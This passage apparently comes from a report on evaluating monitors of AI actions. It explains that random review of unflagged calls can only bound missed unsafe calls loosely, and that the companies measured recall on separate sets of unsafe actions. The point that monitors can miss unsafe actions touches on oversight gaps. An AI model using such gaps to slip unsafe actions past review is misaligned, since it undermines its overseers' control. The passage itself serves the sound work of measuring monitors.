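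Finding unsafe calls that no monitor flagged is much harder. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen unflagged calls and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident only that less than 1% of such calls were unsafe. They would have to read about 30,000 to lower that limit to one in 10,000. Real traffic therefore works well for estimating false-alarm rates but poorly for estimating recall, so both companies measured recall on separate sets of unsafe actions.
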